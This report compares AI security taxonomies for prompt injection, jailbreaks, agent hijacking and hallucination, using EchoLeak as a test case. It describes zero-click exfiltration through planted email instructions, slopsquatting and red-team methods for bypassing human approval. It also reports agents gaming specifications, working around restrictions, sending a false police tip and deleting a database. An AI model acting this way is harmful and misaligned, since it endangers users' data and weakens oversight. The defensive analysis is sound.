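CAISI had described a category that fits the incident better six months before it happened. Its January request for information distinguishes attacks through hostile or poisoned data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. The ExploitGym agents were attempting specification gaming, which NIST gives as an example of the third category. In specification gaming, a model meets the measure of success without doing what it is meant to measure.

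Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much milder events. In tests and internal use, Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of the cases showed what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. The tasks were ordinary, such as web searches and data collection.

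On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote in the page's tip form that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not otherwise bar the model from submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

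The false tip is closer to case D, the invented contract date, than to case C. Nobody planted anything, and the model produced a falsehood on its own. Case D lacks the last part of case C, the tool call that carries the result out of the conversation.

| | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Only if one agent can be another's attacker | No |
| Agent Goal Hijack | For agents that gave up their own tasks | No |
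| Excessive agency | Yes, since agents could reach more than OpenAI intended | Yes, since the model could submit forms on live sites |
| Cascading failure | Partly | No |
| Rogue Agents | Mostly | Hardly, since it was one act under a loose instruction |
| CAISI's uncompromised models | Yes | Perhaps, if a false tip harms the integrity of police records |

Excessive agency is the only OWASP entry in the table that fits both incidents reasonably well, and Anthropic's response mostly addressed that risk. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It also thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. The police website contained no planted instructions, so a filter for them would have found nothing there.

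Security practitioners have argued over whether agents like OpenAI's really "went rogue". In *Rogue Agents*, a post for Evoke, the agent-security company he runs, Rebholz dismisses the dispute as semantic and no help in detecting such agents. He is probably right about detection, since an alarm for an agent that is breaking into another company can work without a theory of why. But the repair depends on the cause. If the email assistant's log shows a private file going to an unknown address, somebody has to search the context for a planted instruction. If they find one, they can screen incoming mail and block its sender. Otherwise, those measures would leave the fault in place, and they have to examine the task, the assistant's permissions and the model's training.

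## Is hallucination a security threat, a quality defect or a harm?

Models usually state falsehoods, such as the police tip and the invented deadline in case D, in the same confident tone as facts, so the reader gets no warning.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of an LLM's training, in which it learns to predict text, is enough to make some errors inevitable. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be predicted from anything else, so a model that saw the date once or never in its training text has little to distinguish it from any other date. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a model with no further training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

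Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, think the usual scoring of models encourages guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Since guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has some chance of being right, developers who tune their models for such benchmarks get models that guess.

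If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one point, a model's expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that it is right, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt rules like this and state them in the instructions, because another specialised hallucination test would do little while the leaderboards still reward guessing.

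Human feedback during training adds to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a model trained on their ratings is rewarded more for a plausible invention than for an answer of "I don't know."

It is less clear how far developers can reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can agree with the truth on every possible input. But the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the correct output, which makes little allowance for a model that declines to answer. *SHS* also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well which of their own answers are correct, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This suggests that better scoring could make use of that ability.

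### What a "hallucination rate" counts

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a test around this argument. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one on a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026 the firm replaced it with version 1.1, which drops the questions that had become too easy or were already public (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Models have to answer the new version's 3,000 questions from memory, without tools.

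The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula includes only questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of these on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. The other 9% or so are partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate is nonetheless roughly 57% (12 ÷ 21), because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the responses that weren't correct.

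LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. It can be wrong on at most 8% of all the questions, a smaller share than Fable 5.2 gets wrong. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers and declines most of the other questions, so it rarely misleads users but isn't very useful to them.

Among the larger models, Google's have the lowest rates. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) each guessed on 4% of the questions they did not get right.

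Hallucination rates from different tests are hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same afternoon. Five days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model, down from 92% for its predecessor. Both companies could be right, because Artificial Analysis chooses hard questions and excludes correct answers when it calculates the rate. Its rate can therefore be high for a model that rarely errs in ordinary use.

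None of these figures measures severity, because the test counts every question the same, whether it concerns a drug dose or an obscure point of history, and nobody acts on the answers. The test is also quite different from case D, where the assistant had the user's emails in its context and didn't need to remember anything. Assistants can still hallucinate when given documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those tools are now old, and current ones may do much better.

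In another of the firm's tests, which comes closer to measuring what matters, agents draft legal documents and three judges check each draft against its sources. A draft gets no credit if it contains a *material* hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A wrong deadline should therefore fail a draft, though a wrong middle initial might not.

### From a false sentence to damage

In Case D, someone loses money only if several things go wrong. The assistant wrongly gives 30 June as the date for signing, the user believes it and doesn't open the contract, and nobody else mentions the real date before it passes. The likelihood of harm is the product of the probabilities of these steps. Suppose 3% of such replies are false, users act on half of the false ones, and a colleague catches four out of five of those mistakes. Then 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.003, so three in a thousand replies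 lead to harm.

Severity is separate from likelihood. If the other party is happy to sign a week late, the user may only have to apologize for the invented date, but the same error could lose them the whole contract. Halving the error rate would make neither outcome less severe, and it might not even halve their likelihood, because people who find an assistant usually right may stop checking it.

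Court cases provide the best record of what happens when people rely on invented facts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers produced copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Besides the initial error, the judge faulted the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the cases after they were challenged.

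Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of such decisions. It listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. According to the vendor Vaquill, it had grown by half to 2,184 by 10 October, with 1,492 of those in the United States. The database includes cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and mostly excludes mere allegations. It can't be used to calculate a rate, since nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Some of the growth may also have occurred because judges and opponents now look for fake citations.

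Nearly the same falsehood can lead to very different outcomes. In Western Australia, a man representing himself cited authorities that did not exist, and the court dismissed his appeal for lack of merit without fining him. A court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's legal costs. In all these cases somebody checked the citations, which limited the damage to wasted time, costs and embarrassment, but an unchecked fake precedent could decide a case.

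*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) depended on whether the airline or its customer was responsible for checking a chatbot's answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

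Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the ruling does not explain how the chatbot worked, so the error may not have been an LLM hallucination. A hallucination would have led to the loss in the same way. The New York lawyers paid for their error because they had a professional duty to verify what they filed. Moffatt had no such duty, so the company that provided the chatbot paid.

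### Package names that attackers can register

The falsehoods described so far involved no attacker, but in software an attacker can exploit a falsehood without causing it. Programmers build on packages, ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for attacks that exploit these recommendations.

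The attacker asks popular models for code, collects the package names they invent, and registers malicious packages under those names. When a developer later asks a similar question, gets one of those names and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. The attacker never has to contact the developer or tamper with the model. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) points out that anyone with an email address can register a package and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's uploads. He estimates that a search for names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160.

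Spracklen and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The only open-weight model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. The best commercial models had hardly improved, since the lowest rate in the earlier study was also 3.6%. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up, and he notes that retrieval could eliminate the errors.

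His figures also show how much the measured hallucination rate depends on the counting rules. Earlier versions of his paper counted some correct code as hallucinated, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. When he removed those cases and checked every name against the live registries, each model's rate fell by about a fifth.

Repetition matters more to an attacker than the hallucination rate. A package name that a model invents only once is of no use, but all five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Outsiders cannot register all of those names. Four, for example, are in a part of npm that belongs to an existing organisation.

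People registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers out. His list of shared names was accidentally public during that time, but people registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones. The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect, however. More worrying, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

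If about 4% of package mentions are invented and somebody registers about 1% of the invented names, roughly one mention in 2,500 would lead to a package registered after the model invented its name. The true figure depends on whether people register the names that models repeat most often, as a competent attacker would. A successful attack is just as severe when it is rare, because the attacker can run code on the victim's machine.

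Looking a package name up in the registry fails as a check once an attacker has registered that name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, used 300 prompts to test coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the suspect names their system flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. To catch those, they needed a classifier that also uses the name itself and the package's registry data. Churilov would not have counted these names as hallucinations, since the packages existed when the models named them, but a developer who installs the wrong one has the same problem.

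### How the taxonomies treat a falsehood

NIST classifies false output differently in two documents. In their taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues treat the false summary in case B as a violation of integrity, because an adversary caused it, and leave out case D. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) covers risks that arise with or without an adversary. Its twelve risks range from help with chemical weapons to environmental damage. One is confabulation, NIST's word for confidently stated false content that may mislead users. The term also covers output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements.

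AI 600-1 separates confabulation from several risks that people often confuse with it. It puts prompt injection under information security, large-scale disinformation under information integrity (which is not the "integrity" of the security triad), and excessive trust in a system under human-AI configuration. Case D therefore falls under both confabulation, for the invented date, and human-AI configuration, for the user's failure to question it. This makes incidents harder to count, but it suggests two different fixes.

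OWASP covers both false output and reliance on it in one entry, Misinformation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 version covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The definition excludes an answer so absurd that nobody would act on it. In 2023 OWASP called the corresponding entry Overreliance, which put the emphasis on the user. The mention of workflows and agents matters because software can also rely on a false statement, without recognising that it is odd. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place in 2026, although Invicti, a security vendor, notes that it would have ranked far higher on incident records alone.

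| | Case B, the planted false summary | Case D, the invented date | An invented package name that an attacker registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation | Left out | Probably left out, since nobody attacks the model |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security | Confabulation | Confabulation, and arguably information security |
| OWASP's Misinformation | Yes, as well as prompt injection | Yes | Yes |

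The case in the last column is the difficult one to classify. The model's error is spontaneous, as in case D, but an attacker still gets into the developer's system. A taxonomy that sorts false outputs by whether an attacker caused them will miss this, because the attacker comes in only after the error.

### Does it belong with security?

Slopsquatting is the best argument for classifying hallucination as a security threat. A predictable error that an outsider can exploit is a vulnerability, even if the developer meant no harm. Agents strengthen the argument. The Replit coding agent that deleted a production database did as much damage as a hostile intruder would have. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would have stopped either one, and security engineers usually write such rules.

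OWASP doesn't require an attacker for hallucination to count as a security problem. In one scenario from its 2025 entry, a company's medical chatbot gives patients bad information, and the company loses in court. OWASP attributes this breakdown of safety and security to poor oversight and an unreliable model.

Treating every credible false answer as a security matter seems too broad, because it makes security teams responsible for the accuracy of whatever the company's models produce, from tax advice to train times. They have few tools for this work. In case D, there is no malicious sender to block and no malicious instruction for a filter to find. The fixes that help are training the model to decline, showing the passage that supports each answer, and making the user confirm important dates. The people who work on the product are responsible for all three.

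Spontaneous errors are also easier to predict than errors an attacker provokes. An assistant that invents dates for 3% of contracts in a test will probably do so at about the same rate next month, provided the contracts and the model stay much the same. An attacker who reads the test results, however, can look for the cases the test missed. Security teams plan for such attackers, but this takes a lot of work and makes little sense for errors that occur only by chance.

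The better rule is to treat a hallucination as a quality defect unless an outsider can exploit it or the output can trigger a privileged action without a check. Invented package names meet the first condition, and the Replit agent met the second. Case D meets neither, but the user who misses the deadline has still suffered a harm, perhaps a larger one than the supplier's false summary causes in case B. If the assistant could also cancel contracts whose deadlines had passed, the product team would still fix the invented date in the same way, but a security engineer would have good reason to ask why the assistant could cancel anything without a person's approval.

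## How do the main taxonomies arrange the four threats?

Seven widely used schemes cover at least some of these threats, but arrange them differently, largely because they sort on different features. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and controls. OWASP publishes two lists of priorities, one for LLM applications and one for agents. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, which breaks attacks into steps, and CWE, which catalogues the software flaws that let attacks succeed. Microsoft lists the ways agents fail, and the MIT AI Risk Repository covers harms of every kind, from fraud to job losses.

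One incident can therefore have several correct labels. EchoLeak, the exploit that leaked data from Microsoft's Copilot, is a useful test because it is well documented and closely resembles case C, the forwarded file.

### The EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's own mail and documents. Willison (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. When Copilot later reads the email while helping its recipient, it gathers confidential material from elsewhere and sends it out in a request the attacker can observe, without the recipient having to click anything.

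*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: the outsider's email, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and a way for data to leave. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, reports that the attack also bypassed several defences, including Microsoft's prompt injection filter.

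Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711 (a CVE is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability in one product). Microsoft knows of no attack that used the flaw against a customer.

### What the attacker wants and controls

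Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, they group attacks first by goal: making the system unavailable, damaging the integrity of its output, obtaining private information, or misusing the system for something its owner prohibits. A fifth heading covers attacks on the supply chain, the components a developer takes from others, although this is more a route of attack than a goal.

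Attacks that share a goal are further divided by the attacker's capabilities. The attacker may control some of the training data, send queries to the model, control resources that the model reads as it runs, or control the model itself. A user who types a prompt needs only query access. The supplier in case B cannot query the assistant but controls one of the resources it reads, an email.

NIST's index gives each attack a number that can be misleading about the attacker's goal. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. "Prompt Injection", which here presumably means the direct kind, is NISTAML.018 and appears under those three and misuse. Both numbers look like subdivisions of NISTAML.01, the code for availability, so someone relying on the number alone would record every prompt injection as an attempt to take a system down. An incident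 report therefore needs to state the goal as well.

Under the taxonomy, EchoLeak is a privacy compromise through indirect prompt injection by an attacker with control over a resource. This classification covers what the attacker was after and how little access the attack required, but not what Copilot did between reading the email and losing the data. A narrower privacy entry in the index, "Compromising connected resources", comes closer to describing that step, but no entry is called agent hijacking. The taxonomy dates from March 2025 and has less than a page on agent security.

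Jailbreaks have no number of their own either. Case A, the fake bank message, would go under misuse as a prompt injection. But the index doesn't list *indirect* injection under misuse, so the planted jailbreak, where a stranger's email gets the assistant to write the fake message, has no proper place. The codes describe attacks but don't rate them, and Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because that depends too much on the application.

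### OWASP's two lists

The 2026 LLM list ranks ten risks by priority. The first five, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain attacks, and data or model poisoning. Unbounded consumption, in which an attacker overloads an application or runs up its computing bill, is sixth. Misinformation is seventh, and hidden context exposure, which covers leaks of system prompts and similar material, is eighth. Weaknesses in the similarity search that retrieves documents for the model are ninth, and improper output handling is last. The list mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with design mistakes, such as excessive agency, and results, such as sensitive information disclosure. A serious incident usually involves all three, so it usually falls under several entries.

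OWASP separates some neighbouring entries. According to Respan, prompt injection concerns what goes into the model, misinformation concerns output that is wrong, and improper output handling concerns output that other software uses unsafely. The email assistant produces misinformation if it invents a signing date. Running the model's text as a command without checking it is improper output handling, even if the text is exactly what the user wanted.

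Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the 2026 edition's LLM list applies while the model is a component of an application. A separate list for agents applies once the model is an actor, meaning that it can call tools, remember things between sessions and affect other systems. The agentic list includes goal hijack, tool misuse, memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents. Its other five entries cover abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, insecure messages between agents, and people's misplaced trust in an agent, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists as Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.

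The distinction affects which records investigators need, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. They can find evidence of a component's failure in the log of prompts and replies, but need the record of tool calls and messages between agents to reconstruct what an actor did. The same comparison treats risks on the LLM list as lasting only for a session, but OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection includes injections that write to memory and affect later sessions. The LLM list also still includes excessive agency, which is largely about tools. Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them.

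EchoLeak is one of them. On the LLM list it fits four entries:

- prompt injection, because the instructions arrived in an email
- sensitive information disclosure, because confidential data left the organisation
- excessive agency, at least arguably, because Copilot could reach far more than it needed to deal with a stranger's message
- improper output handling, because the model's output could cause a request to an outside address

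Invicti notes that the 2026 entry explicitly covers software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in a model's output.

OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as its example of Agent Goal Hijack in its agentic list. That label emphasizes the model's change of purpose and draws attention away from how the data left the system. A fixed rule in the surrounding software could have blocked the leak at that point, however badly the email had misled the model.

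### The steps of an attack

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations produced in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). ATLAS has two main levels. Tactics are the attacker's aims at each phase, from reconnaissance to impact, and techniques are the actions that achieve them. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics in the version of February 2026. An analyst codes an incident as a sequence of techniques.

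MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051) describes the technique as a possible foothold for the attacker's later steps. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS data, places it under the tactic "Execution" and describes three variants: direct, indirect and triggered. A user's action or a system event sets off the triggered variant.

MITRE gives jailbreaks a separate entry, *LLM Jailbreak* (AML.T0054), which is unusually broad because it includes attacks that change the model's weights or safety mechanisms. Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing has therefore jailbroken it without writing a prompt, which would not count under the definitions from NIST, OWASP or Microsoft. MITRE also doesn't require the attacker to be the user. ATLAS therefore handles the planted jailbreak best of these schemes, because an analyst can give it both codes without contradiction.

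MITRE's taxonomy fits case A less well. It links jailbreaks to evading defences and gaining privileges, such as the use of tools, which makes sense if the jailbreak is a means to something else, but the user in case A wants only the text. The boundary between jailbreaks and direct injection is also unclear, because MITRE's entry for direct injection, *Direct*, lists generating harmful content as one of its uses.

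ATLAS covers hallucination only as something an attacker can exploit. One technique is discovering what a model hallucinates, and another is publishing something under the invented name. Together they describe slopsquatting, the registration of package names that models make up. Case D, the invented deadline, doesn't fit in ATLAS because it involved no attack.

In MITRE's ATLAS, EchoLeak begins with indirect prompt injection and ends with *LLM Data Leakage* (AML.T0057), which covers leaks of information from data sources connected to the model. A full coding would add the steps in between. The sequence shows defenders several places to interrupt the attack. But Copilot's broad access to documents gets no code because it was not an action by the attacker, although the attack would have achieved little without it.

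### The flaw in the software

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. A CVE record, which identifies one vulnerability in one product, normally carries a CWE code for the mistake behind it. The entry most people would look up for prompt injection is *CWE-1427*, which applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE places it under command injection (CWE-77).

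In the entry's notes for people who assign codes, MITRE advises that a different CWE might be needed for jailbreaking, or for prompts built from third-party sources that the developer shouldn't have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. Cases B and C are indirect injections and case A is a jailbreak, so none of them clearly matches the entry, even though "prompt injection" is one of its alternative names.

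The entry best fits input with a fixed form, as in MITRE's first example. A chatbot takes the IDs of two weaknesses and explains the difference between them. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the IDs and gets the poem. The developer can prevent this by accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits. That would not work for an email, which has no fixed form. Yet MITRE rates the effectiveness of sanitising input as high without limiting the rating to fixed-form input, which reflects the expectation that David C warned against.

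A second example gives worse design guidance. An agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its system prompt, and MITRE suggests improving it by telling the model not to reveal the token. MITRE mentions only afterwards that the secret could be left out. OWASP's 2026 list, as Invicti quotes it, advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context and to keep no secrets there.

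The neighbouring entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check a generative model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. Because it describes a missing control rather than an attack, it could apply to any of the four cases, including case D if the product should have checked the date before showing it.

The code on EchoLeak's record has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record held by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows CWE-77, command injection, as of August 2025. The current copy at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, shows CWE-74, the general injection category one level above CWE-77. Microsoft, which assigned the code, did not use CWE-1427 in either version, although MITRE had published that entry nearly seven months before the flaw became public. MITRE's caution about indirect injection makes that choice defensible.

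Classifying EchoLeak as CWE-74 correctly groups it with decades of earlier injection flaws, but the code doesn't show that an LLM was involved. A reader learns that only from the description. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page lists 19 vulnerabilities, the newest from August 2026, but not EchoLeak, so anyone who used the page to count prompt injections would miss one of the best-known cases.

### Failures and harms

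Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The taxonomy uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse, and security failures from safety failures. Safety failures don't require an attacker, so hallucination fits in that category. Jailbreaks are listed as a new failure only when they spread through several agents.

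The second version of Microsoft's taxonomy, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026), adds seven failure modes, including goal hijacking, after a year of attacks on deployed agents. The first version's entry for agent compromise didn't sufficiently separate how an attacker gets control from what the attacker does to the agent's goal. In goal hijacking, planted instructions look like part of the legitimate task and redirect the agent's goal without fully compromising the agent.

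This is narrower than OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack. Case C is a doubtful fit, because forwarding a private file has little to do with summarising the day's mail. It would fit better if the email presented forwarding the file as a step needed to finish the summary.

Another new failure mode, session context contamination, covers a case that the OWASP lists leave unresolved. An attacker introduces data early in a session that later biases the agent's reasoning without triggering a safety control at any step. This describes the mistaken order well, in which a supplier's false claim leads the assistant to buy from the wrong company. Microsoft found such attacks highly effective and hard to detect, since neither the planted data nor any later step looks clearly abnormal.

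The red team succeeded most consistently by bypassing human approval. It sometimes wore people down with approval requests and sometimes split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. Cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection, was the most reliable entry method. These findings give the taxonomy some empirical support, but Microsoft reports frequencies as "high" or "very high" without counts, and its testers chose what to attack.

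EchoLeak belongs under cross-domain prompt injection, an older failure that agents make worse, and perhaps also under goal hijacking. Developers can test for either failure, but the labels don't show what data left the organisation or why Copilot had access to it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. Slattery and colleagues first released it in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks, sorted in two ways. A causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy divides them among seven subjects, including privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use and socioeconomic harm.

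The causal taxonomy separates cases B and D, which look identical to the user. A human intentionally caused the false summary, while an AI unintentionally produced the invented date. But prompt injection and agent hijacking fall into the same subdivision, for attacks on AI systems. EchoLeak counts as an intentional human act after deployment, in the privacy and security domain. A regulator could use that classification to compare EchoLeak with harms from discrimination or fraud. An engineer would learn almost nothing from it, since the same classification would fit the theft of a chatbot's stored conversations through a stolen password.

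### The schemes side by side

A dash in the table means that the scheme has no real place for the threat. The CWE column covers only CWE-1426 and CWE-1427.

| | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP, LLM list | OWASP, agentic list | ATLAS | CWE | Microsoft | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Direct or indirect injection, under the attacker's goal | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack, if it redirects an agent | LLM Prompt Injection | CWE-1427, doubtful for indirect cases | Cross-domain prompt injection, for indirect cases | Attacks on AI systems |
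| Jailbreak | Prompt injection, under misuse | Prompt Injection | — | LLM Jailbreak | — | Multi-agent jailbreaks only | Attacks on AI systems, or malicious use |
| Agent hijacking | Indirect injection, under the attacker's goal | Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency | Agent Goal Hijack | Several techniques in sequence | — | Goal hijacking or agent compromise | Attacks on AI systems |
| Hallucination | — | Misinformation | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, in part | Only if an attacker exploits it | CWE-1426, if a check was missing | Hallucinations | False or misleading information |

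Only prompt injection appears in every column. Agent hijacking has a named class only in the two schemes written for agents. An organisation that reports only by NIST's attack codes will have no hallucinations in its statistics, even if its users encounter many. One that uses only the agentic list will have trouble recording case A.

Incidents with the same codes can still require different investigations, because the codes don't indicate where to look for evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made the agent collect data from the inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. Most of these schemes would code the two attacks alike. But the agent in ShadowLeak ran on the provider's servers,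 so the victim's browser and an employer's monitoring of its own computers might show no trace of the transfer.

### Do the official mappings resolve the overlaps?

Overlap within one list is not necessarily a defect. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes a chain of four agentic entries in which a goal hijack leads to tool misuse, which sets off cascading failures that people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. Each entry identifies a different link with its own remedy, so an analyst who has to choose one would leave out the other three.

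Incidents that fit several categories are hard to count consistently. Ten incidents like EchoLeak would produce forty entries if analysts recorded each one under all four matching categories on the LLM list, but ten if they chose one category per incident. One company might then record all ten as prompt injections, while another records them as data leaks.

OWASP's 2025 LLM list linked to other frameworks under each entry. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces those links with a single appendix, which maps the ten risks to nine frameworks and specifies the version of each. OWASP also reuses its numbers between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption, so an old finding that cites LLM06 without a year is ambiguous.

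The nine include ATLAS, CWE, the agentic list and two NIST documents: the generative AI profile (AI 600-1) and the general AI Risk Management Framework. They do not include NIST's taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, or Microsoft's and MIT's schemes. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released a month later, connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act.

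Such a mapping helps with planning, because a company that already follows an ISO standard can see which OWASP risks its controls address and which they leave open. Translating incident records is harder when the original label lacks a distinction that the other taxonomy makes. OWASP's Prompt Injection entry (LLM01) includes jailbreaks, while ATLAS lists the two separately. An analyst can convert either ATLAS code to LLM01, but an incident recorded only as LLM01 could involve either technique or both, so someone would have to go back to the evidence to assign the ATLAS code.

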